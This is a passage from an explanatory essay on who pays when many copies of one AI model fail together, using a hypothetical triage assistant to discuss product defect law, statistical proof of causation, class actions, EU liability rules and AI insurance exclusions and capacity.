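The reasoning in *Boston Scientific* is easier to apply to copies of one model than to pacemakers, because some of the pacemakers probably had sound seals, whereas every copy of a model version has the same weights. Once a replay has shown that one copy misreads the drug name, no patient should have to prove that her clinic's copy does too. The developer could still argue that some copies were safe in practice, for example because a clinic's own software checked every drug name first. It could also argue that a triage assistant isn't comparable to a pacemaker, though a tool that decides who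 needs an ambulance seems close enough. That argument would be much stronger for a model that recommends films.

The ruling would not make the developer pay everyone who had used the assistant. The pacemaker patients had undergone surgery, but an update can repair the assistant. Someone who needed an invasive examination because of the wrong advice might have a claim, but a clinic that spent a week rechecking its records probably wouldn't, because the Directive doesn't cover such purely financial losses.

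The ruling's implications are less clear for a model that performs worse than predicted but has no identifiable flaw. If the assistant makes 4 serious errors per 100,000 consultations instead of 2, every copy has the same excess risk, and a court might find them all defective because people were entitled to expect the rate the developer advertised. But a model that met that rate would still have made about half of those errors, so an injured patient would have to show that the defect caused her own injury.

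## Can a model's failure statistics prove one person's claim?

A patient who proves that the triage assistant makes too many serious errors can still lose her case, because she must also prove that the defect harmed her. American courts distinguish general causation, which means that a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from individual (or specific) causation, which means that it caused this claimant's harm.

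The distinction comes mainly from cases about toxic substances. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, illustrates it with smoking. Research in the 1950s found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. This helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but it couldn't identify which smokers would have developed the disease anyway. Green and colleagues think that applying group results to one person goes beyond what epidemiology can do. Courts still do this because they have to decide each claim.

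A patient on the misread blood thinner hardly needs statistics. A replay shows that the assistant misreads the name, and her transcript shows it did so in her case. She still needs a doctor to testify that going to hospital sooner would have prevented her injury. Statistics matter more when the errors have nothing in common. Suppose serious errors rise from 5 a month to 12 because of an update, and the errors are scattered across patients of all ages and complaints. About 5 of the 12 patients would have received bad advice anyway, and nothing in their records shows which ones.

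### The doubling rule

In an American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. If errors rise from the usual 5 a month to 12, the increase accounts for 7 of them, so the chance that it harmed any one of the 12 patients is 7 in 12, or 58%. More generally, if the failure rate is r times its usual level, the increase accounts for (r − 1)/r of the failures. That share is more than half only if r is more than 2, so lawyers call this the doubling rule. At 9 errors a month, r is 1.8 and the share is 44%, so all nine patients would lose, although the increase harmed four of them.

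In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Kozinski (1995) explained for a federal appeals court how statistics can prove causation when nobody knows the mechanism. If 50 people eat at the same restaurant and get food poisoning that night, the food was probably bad, even if none is left to test. In the case itself, two children blamed their limb defects on Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that about 17.5 million American women took between 1957 and 1982. No published study had found a link. The court required proof that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of such defects, and the children lost.

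Some other courts treat a relative risk of 2 as a minimum. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists decisions on the question, including a 2001 ruling in New York that required a risk more than twice as high. But a federal court in New Jersey described the figure as one piece of evidence among others. Green and colleagues explain why a smaller increase can be enough. If genes account for half of the cases of a disease that would occur without the product, and the claimant doesn't have those genes, an increase of just over 50% makes the product the more likely cause.

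The same reasoning could help a patient in a month with nine errors. Suppose three of the usual five errors happen because patients forget to mention a symptom, and the update has no effect on those. A patient whose transcript shows that she mentioned every symptom can rule out those three. That leaves two ordinary errors and four extra ones, so the chance that the update harmed her is 67%.

### When the ratio misleads

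Before using the doubling rule, a claimant has to show that the failure rate really rose. If 5 errors are expected each month, any month with 11 or more satisfies the rule, and an assistant whose failure rate is exactly as predicted will have such a month by chance in about 15% of years. Every patient harmed in that month could then claim that a rise in the failure rate probably caused their injury, even though the rate had not risen.

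Even a real increase is hard to measure from one month. If errors are independent, 12 errors are consistent with a true rate from 1.2 to 4.2 times the prediction, so the share of errors due to the increase could be between 19% and 76%. If the assistant averaged 12 errors a month for a year, or 144 in total, the range for the true rate would narrow to between 2.0 and 2.8 times the prediction, and the claimants' case would be much stronger.

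An average can also hide large differences between patients. Green and colleagues cite an example in which risk rises 50% overall because it is five times as high for a tenth of the population and almost unchanged for everyone else. Suppose there were nine errors in a month, and all four of the extra errors involved the blood thinner. Those four patients would have nearly certain claims, and the other five would have none. If a court treated all nine patients as identical, every claim would fail because fewer than half of the errors were extra.

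An update can also prevent some errors while causing others. If it prevented three of the usual five and added seven new ones, the total would be nine. The doubling rule would give each patient a 44% chance of having been harmed by the update, but the update would have caused seven of the nine errors, or 78%. Epidemiologists face the same sort of problem when they treat the excess share as the probability that an exposure caused one person's illness, as Greenland and Robins (1988) discuss in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*.

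AI developers can repeat the same consultation without the suspected cause, which is impossible with drugs. Suppose one patient's consultation fails in 90 of 100 replays on the new version and in 3 of 100 on the old one. The chance that the update caused her bad advice is at least 87 in 90, or 97%, whatever the monthly total was. If it failed in 45 replays on the new version and 40 on the old one, the replays would show only that the chance was at least 11%, and she would need other evidence.

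The result depends on which version the court uses for comparison. Two versions can be equally safe overall but give bad advice to different patients, so a patient who would have been fine with the old version might still have received bad advice from another version that met the predicted failure rate. A fairer test would replay her consultation on several acceptable versions. If nearly all of them recommend going to hospital, the defect probably harmed her, but if half recommend waiting, her case was probably difficult for any model of that standard.

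### Paying for a share of the harm

The doubling rule makes the developer pay either too much or too little in total. At 12 errors a month, the developer could owe 12 full awards although the increase harmed only 7 people. At 9 errors, it would owe nothing, although the increase harmed 4 people. Under proportional liability, it would pay each claimant a share of her damages equal to the probability that the defect caused her injury. Twelve claimants would each receive 7/12 of their damages, and nine would each receive 4/9, so the total would match the harm in both cases. Judge Richard Posner was a leading supporter of this idea, according to Green and colleagues, but as of 2011 courts had not adopted it for toxic substances.

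In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court of Massachusetts allowed damages for a lost chance of survival. If a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance from 40% to 10% and the patient dies, the ordinary rule gives the family nothing, because the patient would probably have died anyway. The Massachusetts rule gives the family 30% of the full damages. The court limited its decision to medical malpractice, but a patient whom a triage assistant told to wait would often have the same problem of proof.

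One objection is that nobody receives the right amount. Seven of the 12 patients get only 58% of what they lost, and the other five get 58% for injuries they would have suffered anyway. This matters less for deterrence, because the developer pays for the harm it added, but it is a serious problem for someone who can no longer work and receives little more than half of their losses.

Proportional liability could also make a developer pay a lot for bad luck. Even if its assistant's underlying error rate exactly matched the prediction, the developer would owe something after every month with more than five errors and get nothing back after months with fewer. If courts calculated the excess month by month, the developer would pay the equivalent of about ten full awards in an average year, compared with about three if they calculated it over the whole year. Requiring strong evidence of an increase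 before awarding anything would reduce this further, but some people harmed by small increases would then receive nothing.

The parties would also dispute which baseline to use. A developer that had predicted 8 errors instead of 5 would owe each of the 12 patients a third of her damages rather than 7/12. If the developer's own tests had shown a lower rate, the court should use that rate instead.

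Proportional liability therefore makes most sense as a fallback. If replays can identify the patients the defect harmed, those patients should receive full compensation and the others should receive none. Proportional liability is more reasonable when the errors are scattered, the increase in errors is well established and nobody can tell which patients the defect harmed.

### Statistical significance in court

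American courts use statistical significance in discrimination cases to help judge whether a pattern is due to chance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered grand jury selection in a Texas county where about 79% of the population was Mexican American. Of the 870 people summoned over 11 years, 339 were Mexican American, while random selection would have produced about 688. The difference was about 29 standard deviations (a measure of how far results usually vary by chance). The Court said in a footnote that, in samples this large, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Later that year, it applied the same reasoning to teacher hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*.

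The triage assistant is expected to make five errors a month, with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. Nine errors are 1.8 standard deviations above the prediction and 12 are 3.1 above it, so only the second month is suspicious by this test. But the test was meant for large samples. A normal curve would give a result at least 3.1 standard deviations above the prediction about 1 time in 1,100, while the actual chance of 12 or more errors is about 1 in 180.

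A statistically significant result also doesn't show that any particular person was a victim. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government had proved a pattern of discrimination, the employer had to show that it had rejected each applicant for a lawful reason. American product liability law has no general rule that shifts the burden of proof this way.

Statistical significance and the doubling rule can easily give opposite results. If the assistant made 6 errors a month instead of 5 for ten years, the difference would be nearly five standard deviations, but there would be only a 17% chance that the increase harmed any given victim. If a small group of clinics expected one error and had three, that chance would be 67%, but three or more errors would occur by luck 8% of the time.

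The U.S. Supreme Court case *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of the company's sales. Doctors had told the company that some users had lost their sense of smell. By September 2003 one doctor had seen 10 such patients, and by February 2004 nine people had sued. Meanwhile the company forecast strong growth without mentioning the reports. When the reports became public, its share price fell from $13.55 to $11.97, and investors sued for fraud.

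The company argued that the reports couldn't matter to investors unless they were statistically significant. The Court rejected that rule. According to FaegreBD's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, the Court observed that doctors, regulators and courts often act on evidence of causation that isn't statistically significant, and that investors might reasonably do so too. Companies still don't have to disclose every report, and statistical significance remains relevant, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* points out.

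The decision would make it risky for a listed AI company to hide a cluster of serious failures from its investors because the number was too small to be statistically significant. It helps an injured patient much less, because the Court assumed that the investors' allegations were true and did not decide whether Zicam had damaged anyone's sense of smell. An investor may want to know about even a 10% chance that a company will have to withdraw its main product, but a patient who could show only a 10% chance that a defect had harmed them would normally lose.

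Regulators, too, can act on weaker evidence than courts can. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote that an agency may restrict a toxic substance despite a very low probability that it causes harm, whereas a tort claimant must show a probability above 50%. A court borrowing a threshold from discrimination or securities law would have to explain why it suited an injury claim. One failure that can be reproduced by replay can prove a flaw, which is a good reason not to always require statistical significance, and *Matrixx* adds little to that reason.

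### One model, many claimants

Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing alone. If a patient could win $100,000 but the experts needed to examine the model would cost $200,000, no sensible lawyer would take her case. Twelve patients with the same claim could split the cost and pay about $17,000 each.

In the United States, a class action lets a few people sue on behalf of many. The members must share at least one important question, and if they seek damages, the common questions must outweigh the individual ones. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women tried to sue Walmart together for discrimination in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court rejected the class largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions, and showing that one manager was biased would do nothing to prove that another was.

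If one algorithm had made those decisions, the women would have had a much better argument, because a court could have tested the algorithm once for everyone. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California decided in May 2025 that job applicants aged 40 and over could together pursue an age discrimination claim against a company whose software screens applicants for many employers. Although the applicants had applied for different jobs, whether the software treated older applicants unfairly was a question common to all of them.

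Failure statistics can still be harder to apply to one person's claim when people decide whether to follow the software. Tenants have sued RealPage, whose pricing software helped to manage 19.7 million rental homes in 2020, and the landlords who used it. The landlords argued that the software only recommended prices, which each of them was free to reject. The tenants alleged that RealPage pressed landlords to accept its prices. A developer of a triage assistant could similarly argue that nurses checked its advice at some clinics but not at others.

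Personalised answers can also divide a class. A chatbot's advice depends on what each person tells it, and it may give two people different answers to the same question. New York City's official chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers. When ten of the reporter's colleagues asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords didn't have to. The ten colleagues could easily have formed a class, but the reporter would have had no claim because the answer she or he received was right.

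Claims are easier to join if the law holds the developer liable for its own decisions as well as for what happened in each conversation. In copyright cases against AI companies, for example, if copying a book to train a model is unlawful, the court mainly needs to know whose books were in the training data. If the unlawful act is producing a passage that resembles a book, the court may have to compare every passage with the original and consider what the user asked for. In the triage case, all the patients could use the same evidence about how the developer tested the update, but each would need separate evidence about their injuries.

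Some laws don't require proof of individual causation. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that a pharmacy chain had used AI to assess applicants' honesty in video interviews, and that this broke a Massachusetts law against lie detector tests. The claim, worth as little as $500 a person, didn't depend on what the software had concluded about anyone. A law could similarly give a fixed sum to every patient who used an untested version of the triage assistant. Such a rule would be easy to enforce, but at $500 for each of 250,000 consultations, the developer would owe $125 million a month, nearly all of it to people who had received good advice.

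A class can also use statistical evidence, within limits. The *Wal-Mart* majority disapproved of what it called "Trial by Formula", in which a court decides the result for a sample of members and applies it to the rest. Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers use a sample to estimate their unpaid hours, because each worker could have used the same sample in a separate case. Replays should pass this test, since a patient suing alone would rely on them too. The developer could replay every class member's consultation on a corrected version, which would be far cheaper than asking doctors to study each one from the beginning.

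American courts rarely allow class actions for serious injuries, because causation and damages differ too much between people. More often, federal courts send similar cases to one judge for the pretrial stages, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. That would let the patients share the evidence about the model while keeping their claims separate. Many patients might not reach court at all, since companies' terms can require private arbitration and rule out class actions, and courts generally enforce these clauses.

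### Evidence that only the developer has

A patient usually has her transcript, while the developer has the model, the test results and the reports from other clinics. To address this imbalance, the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present complicated evidence, such as model logs, in an understandable form.

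A transcript in which the assistant misreads a drug name should make a claim plausible. The patient could then ask the court to order the developer to disclose similar complaints, the tests run before the update and the results of any replays. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. This gives the developer a reason to keep old versions of the model, though the Directive doesn't say what should happen if it deleted one before anyone sued.

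Under the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches safety rules or obviously malfunctions. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever she couldn't prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

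These rules could change the result for the nine patients who fail the doubling test. If a court found the update defective because it missed too many emergencies, a missed heart attack would be typical of that defect. All nine patients might then benefit from the presumption, including the five who would have received bad advice anyway. The developer could defeat some of their claims by showing that an adequate version would have given those patients the same bad advice. That seems fair, because only the developer can easily test how an adequate version would have performed.

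The presumptions also help because the doubling rule doesn't fit every European legal system. German courts, for example, normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so a 58% probability wouldn't be enough. The Directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, and national courts may interpret the word differently.

Claims outside the Directive, such as those for purely financial losses, still depend on national law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made AI-related evidence easier to obtain and use in some of these claims. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and that no successor is planned.

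### Should the first judgment bind later cases?

If one court finds that a version of the assistant misreads the blood thinner's name, it seems wasteful to make the next patient prove it again. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court allowed federal courts to stop a defendant from relitigating an issue it had already lost against someone else, as long as this was fair. But if the developer wins the first case, the next patient can still sue, because she has not yet had a chance to present her own evidence.

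This one-way rule can be unfair when many people sue one after another. If each jury independently had a 30% chance of finding the assistant defective, the chance that at least one of the first ten would do so would be 97%. All later claimants could then rely on that verdict, even if the developer had won the other nine cases. The Supreme Court recognised this danger and allowed judges to disregard a verdict that conflicts with earlier ones.

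European law is more cautious. The Product Liability Directive's preamble would let a court rely on an earlier finding about the same production series, but doesn't require it to. The EU has separate rules for representative actions, in which a consumer organisation or similar body sues on behalf of consumers. Under those rules, a final decision that a company broke the law can be used as evidence in other cases, but it isn't binding in them.

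Whether a judgment should bind later cases depends on what the court decided. If it found that version 14 misreads a drug name, the developer should be bound by that finding unless it has new evidence, because this is a question of fact that anyone with access to that version can check. One jury shouldn't decide for the whole country whether 4 serious errors per 100,000 consultations are too many, since that is partly a question of values. A finding about version 14 also shouldn't apply automatically to version 15. A patient suing over version 15 should first have to show, by replaying the consultation, that it makes the same mistake.

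## Should liability be heavier when losses come all at once, and who can pay?

A court can order a developer to compensate every patient a flaw injured, but the order is worth little if the developer can't pay. A developer can usually pay unrelated claims out of income because they arrive a few at a time, but claims over a shared flaw arrive together and may exceed everything the company owns.

### Four million dollars a year

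Suppose each of the 400 clinics has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss caused by the triage assistant. The expected total is $4 million a year, whether or not the losses are correlated. If they are independent, the total typically varies by about $2 million, and more than 11 losses would occur in fewer than one year in a thousand. If a single flaw affects either every clinic or none, each year has a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $400 million loss.

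A developer with a billion dollars would pay in full whether the losses came separately or all at once, so it would have the same financial reason to take care in both cases. A developer worth $100 million would go bankrupt after the shared failure, and the injured would receive a quarter of what it owed them. It therefore expects to pay $1 million a year instead of $4 million, which reduces its financial reason to take care by three quarters.

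Suppose an extra round of testing costs $800,000 a year and halves the risk, which saves patients $2 million a year on average. A developer liable for all the harm would also save $2 million, so it would run the tests. The $100 million developer would save only $500,000, so it would skip them if it cared only about money.

A developer with only $100 million has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. If it released each update to 100 clinics first and stopped when something went wrong, the worst loss might fall from $400 million to $100 million. That would save patients $3 million a year on average, but the developer would still lose its $100 million. If it gave 200 clinics one model and 200 another, with independent flaws, its expected payments would nearly double because either model could bankrupt it. A developer with few assets can therefore be better off when all its copies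 fail together.

Fear of losing future business narrows the gap. If the developer also expected profits worth another $100 million, its owners would have $200 million at stake. Correlation weakens deterrence only when it raises the loss above what they have at stake. The example assumes that every clinic suffers at once, but the correlation between real harms may be far lower than the correlation researchers measure on test questions. If a flaw harmed patients at only 50 clinics, the developer could pay the whole $50 million.

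Correlation alone doesn't justify heavier liability for a developer that can pay. It doesn't raise the average harm, and damages that exceed the harm would discourage useful products. The usual economic argument for extra damages is that many wrongdoers escape liability, so those who are caught should pay more. That argument is weaker for shared failures, because they are easier to notice and patients can share the cost of proving them.

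Sometimes, though, losses do more harm because they coincide. If 400 clinics stopped using the assistant on the same morning, emergency departments might fill up and patients who had never used it might wait too long. The developer should pay for this added harm where the law allows, but courts often refuse claims for such indirect losses.

Limited assets also affect the choice between strict liability and negligence. Suppose a court would consider it careless to skip the $800,000 tests. Under negligence, a developer that runs them owes nothing after a disaster, so the tests save it $1 million a year and it runs them. Under strict liability, it would still pay for the disasters that the tests didn't prevent, so they would save it only $500,000, less than they cost, and it would skip them. Strict liability compensates more patients, but it can make a poorly funded developer less careful. Negligence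 loses its advantage if the court can't find out which tests the developer ran.

### Capital and compulsory insurance

A regulator could require the developer to hold $400 million before it serves 400 clinics. The developer would then have the full incentive to take care, even if nobody outside the company understood its model. But if investors want an extra 5% a year for money they might lose, the additional $300 million would cost $15 million a year to secure compensation that averages $3 million a year. Only large companies could afford this, and more clinics might come to depend on the same few models.

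A cheaper rule would limit the number of clinics a developer could serve based on its assets. A developer with $100 million could serve 100 clinics, and more once it had raised more money or shown that its safeguards kept a flaw from spreading. This would give it a reason to release updates in stages.

Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's capital to the developer's. Suppose the developer remained liable for the first $100 million and an insurer covered the other $300 million, paying out an average of $3 million a year. Patients would be fully compensated. The developer's incentive to take care would depend on how the insurer set the premium. If running the tests cut the premium by $1.5 million, the developer would save $2 million in all, as much as a wealthy company would. If the insurer charged careful and careless developers the same premium, the developer would save only $500,000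 by testing, the same as with no insurance.

The insurer must therefore be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this as the most basic problem in insuring AI. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. The paper cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. They found that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and inconsistently enforced.

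Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. According to Trout and colleagues, by the 1970s nuclear insurers rated the risk of incidents remarkably accurately despite having very little data. They employed engineers and inspected the plants. An AI insurer would need similar access, such as the right to test every version before its release. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance like that for nuclear plants, partly because insurers would then examine the companies closely.

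### Sharing the bill with deployers

Courts could also make the clinics pay part of the damages. This would add 400 sources of money and give each clinic a reason to choose its supplier carefully and have a nurse check the advice. But a clinic can't correct the model's weights, and a small one may not have $1 million.

Contracts already shift much of the risk to deployers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, and other model providers offer comparable terms. If each of the 400 clinics paid $20,000 a year under such a contract, together they could recover at most $8 million of a $400 million loss. Patients haven't signed these contracts and may be able to sue the developer directly. Several large providers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but not claims over deaths,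 injuries or discrimination.

Trout and colleagues discuss the opposite approach, in which the law makes one company solely liable to the injured, though that company can recover money from others afterwards. Insuring one developer is simpler than insuring a developer and 400 clinics against the same accident, and patients know whom to sue. But the clinics have less reason to check the model's advice, unless the developer can recover money from those that ignored obvious mistakes.

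### Punishing the warning

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and one of Trout's co-authors, proposes collecting some of the money before a catastrophe happens, in cases where the developer couldn't pay for it afterward. When a smaller incident shows that a developer has been risking such a catastrophe, courts could impose large punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss. The award would reflect the catastrophe that could have happened.

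In the triage example, bankruptcy spares the developer an average of $3 million a year. Suppose the same carelessness also causes a warning incident about once every five years, injuring one patient and doing $1 million of harm. An extra $15 million in damages per incident would make up the $3 million a year, and the developer could pay it. If warning incidents came only once in 50 years, the extra damages would have to be $150 million each time, and the developer would go bankrupt again. Weil's approach therefore works best when small failures are much more common than large ones and have the same causes.

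Copies of one model fit that condition fairly well, because a replay can show that an error in one clinic would have occurred in the others too. The court would still have to estimate the probability and cost of something that never happened. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so fifteen times would be hard to defend.

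Punitive damages also raise practical problems. A developer that faces $15 million in punitive damages over a $1 million injury has a strong reason to settle quietly and keep its investigation secret. Some near misses, like Waymo's entries into closed lanes, injure nobody, so nobody has an injury to sue over and only a regulator's fine could punish them. The damages also go to the victim of the warning incident, so if the disaster came anyway, the 400 clinics' patients would still have only the developer's remaining assets to share.

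Insurers tend to want lighter liability instead. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, and that scholars disagree about which policy would do more good.

### The nuclear model

The US government has long shared the risk of nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a reactor accident. All the reactor operators together would pay about the next $13 billion after the accident. The government backs both layers, and the Act caps what the industry owes. Trout and colleagues report that the system has earned the government a modest net revenue.

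A small version for triage software might take the first $100 million from the developer, the next $200 million from the rest of its industry and the last $100 million from the government. Patients would get the full $400 million. But the developer would still expect to pay only $1 million a year, so the scheme alone would not make it more careful. Pressure would have to come from the other companies, which would expect to lose $2 million a year through the developer's mistakes, and from conditions the government attached to its money.

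Nuclear operators supervise one another through a mutual insurer they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout and colleagues describe as critical to the industry's self-regulation. AI developers might find this harder because they compete directly and guard their methods. An inspector from a jointly owned insurer would have to examine unreleased models without revealing their capabilities to the other owners.

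CSIS raises a different doubt about the comparison. The Act covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas a flawed model can cause losses at thousands of businesses that share no regulator. That would make it harder to handle claims and to decide whether a disaster had occurred. Raising the money would be less affected, because the few providers behind most deployments would be easy to find.

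The paper proposes that Congress prepare a layered scheme but hold it back until there are data on losses. Each private policyholder or its insurers would pay about the first $500 million, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars and then the government. These figures come from Trout and colleagues. Both they and the paper prefer this scheme to the federal terrorism insurance programme that Congress created in 2002, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy. They cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

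A government's one real advantage over private insurers is that it can borrow after a disaster, so it doesn't need to keep money idle for a loss that may never come. In the example, it could charge the developer $1 million a year to cover the last $100 million and break even on average. If it charged nothing, taxpayers would subsidise the developers whose copies were most likely to fail together.

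### What makes a shared failure hard to insure

Insurers call the danger that one event will produce claims under many policies at once accumulation risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. They judged representative threats by six conditions for insurability:

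- the loss is random;
- insurers can estimate its probability and size;
- losses are independent of one another;
- the largest possible loss has a limit;
- customers can afford a premium that covers the risk;
- the customer doesn't cause the loss on purpose or through carelessness encouraged by the cover.

According to one assessment, the failure of a widely used model does not meet the conditions for insurability on independence, maximum loss and affordability, and insurers can only partly estimate its probability.

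In the triage example, correlation raises the total premium even though the average loss stays at $4 million. An insurer that wants to be able to pay in 999 years out of 1,000 needs $11 million if the losses are independent. Premiums supply $4 million of that, and the other $7 million costs $350,000 at 5% a year, so the 400 clinics would pay about $4.4 million in total. If the losses are shared, the insurer needs $400 million, and the total premium rises to about $24 million.

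In practice, the difference would be smaller, because the same capital can cover both a hurricane in Florida and an earthquake in Japan, which are unlikely to happen in the same year. Geographic spread doesn't offer the same protection against model failures, because a clinic, a bank and an airline in three countries may all depend on one provider. Even if customers were split evenly among three providers, a third of them would still be exposed to the same failure.

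Leung and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they call the maximum loss unbounded because the number of users keeps growing. An insurer can set a limit in each policy and count its policies, so a thousand policies with a $1 million limit can cost it at most $1 billion. Their ratings also give ordinary false answers from a model the top score for independence, but false answers that come from a flaw in shared weights are not independent.

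A change in the law can also set off many claims at once. If an appeals court ruled that AI models were products, developers and deployers with nothing else in common could face more claims the next day. Trout and colleagues recall that the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts had changed legal doctrine in ways insurers hadn't predicted.

### What the new exclusions say

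Most AI losses have so far fallen under policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. According to the estimate Trout and colleagues give, it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers had not priced this risk, and many have since moved to exclude it.

The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The exclusions define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The triage assistant clearly fits this definition, but driving software is a harder case because a court would have to decide whether braking is a response.

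W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed a much broader exclusion, which would apply whether the use of AI was "actual or alleged". As CSIS points out, a clinic could then lose its cover just because a patient's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. Over 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by April 2026. Approval doesn't mean that an insurer will use the exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use it.

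Broad exclusions remove coverage for much more than accumulation risk. If one clinic connects the assistant to the wrong patient record, the other 399 are unaffected, and an insurer could cover the error like any other professional mistake. A narrower exclusion would apply only to losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues consider this the most workable approach for now, but they warn that without good logs it is often impossible to tell a faulty model from a badly configured one. The insurer and the clinic would need to replay the failed consultation to determine who should pay.

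Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which led the work by Trout and colleagues, offers up to $50 million. Munich Re's product pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed level. These policies could pay for many ordinary failures, but a $50 million policy would cover only an eighth of the $400 million triage loss. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses when one model failure affects the customers of many insurers.

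### One event or a thousand?

Even when a policy covers AI, the payment can depend on what counts as one event. Most liability policies have a deductible, which the customer pays first, and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Both may apply separately to each event. An aggregation clause defines which claims belong to the same event, often based on whether they come from "related" errors.

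Suppose the assistant injures 1,000 patients, each with a claim of $100,000, for a total of $100 million. The developer's policy pays at most $10 million per event.

| Deductible per event | Insurer pays if it is one event | Insurer pays if it is 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10 million | $50 million |
| $250,000 | $10 million | Nothing |

With the small deductible, the developer wants the losses counted as a thousand events and the insurer wants them counted as one. The large deductible reverses their preferences because no single claim reaches $250,000, so the insurer would pay nothing if each claim were a separate event. Many policies also have a yearly limit, which could reduce the $50 million further.

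Billions of dollars in insurance payouts once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses were close in time and place, but Trout and colleagues point out that these tests work poorly for digital failures. The misread drug name, for example, could injure people in Leeds in March and Lyon in June. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify when losses count as one, for instance whether similar false answers traced to one bad dataset do.

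For AI models, a shared cause that replays can confirm is a better test of whether errors count as one event than a shared version. All the errors of one version come from the same weights, so a clause based on versions would turn a year of unrelated mistakes into a single event. It could also split the errors from one flaw into several events if the developer updated the model every week. A clause based on causes would group the blood thinner errors and leave the others separate.

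The clinics' own insurers face the same question on a larger scale. Each policy covers only one clinic's patients, so an insurer with 100 of the clinics could owe $1 million under each policy, or $100 million in total. It will usually have bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, with its own deductible and limit. If the reinsurance covers losses above $20 million per event, the insurer bears $20 million if the reinsurer accepts that the flaw was one event, but all $100 million if the reinsurer successfully argues that there were 100 events of $1 million each.

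Disagreements over vague policy wording can take years to resolve. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed coverage for about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied. They settled in January 2024.

### Who has the money?

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, one of the world's largest insurance brokers, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers weren't yet willing to put enough money at risk to cover the companies that provide AI models. Kalinich thought insurers could cope with a very large loss at one company, but not with one provider's mistake that became "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits if companies worry about gaps in their cover. Its figures for available cover are still informative, because a broker also has a strong incentive to find more. The newspaper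 reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (reported in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list every serious risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits by investors, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

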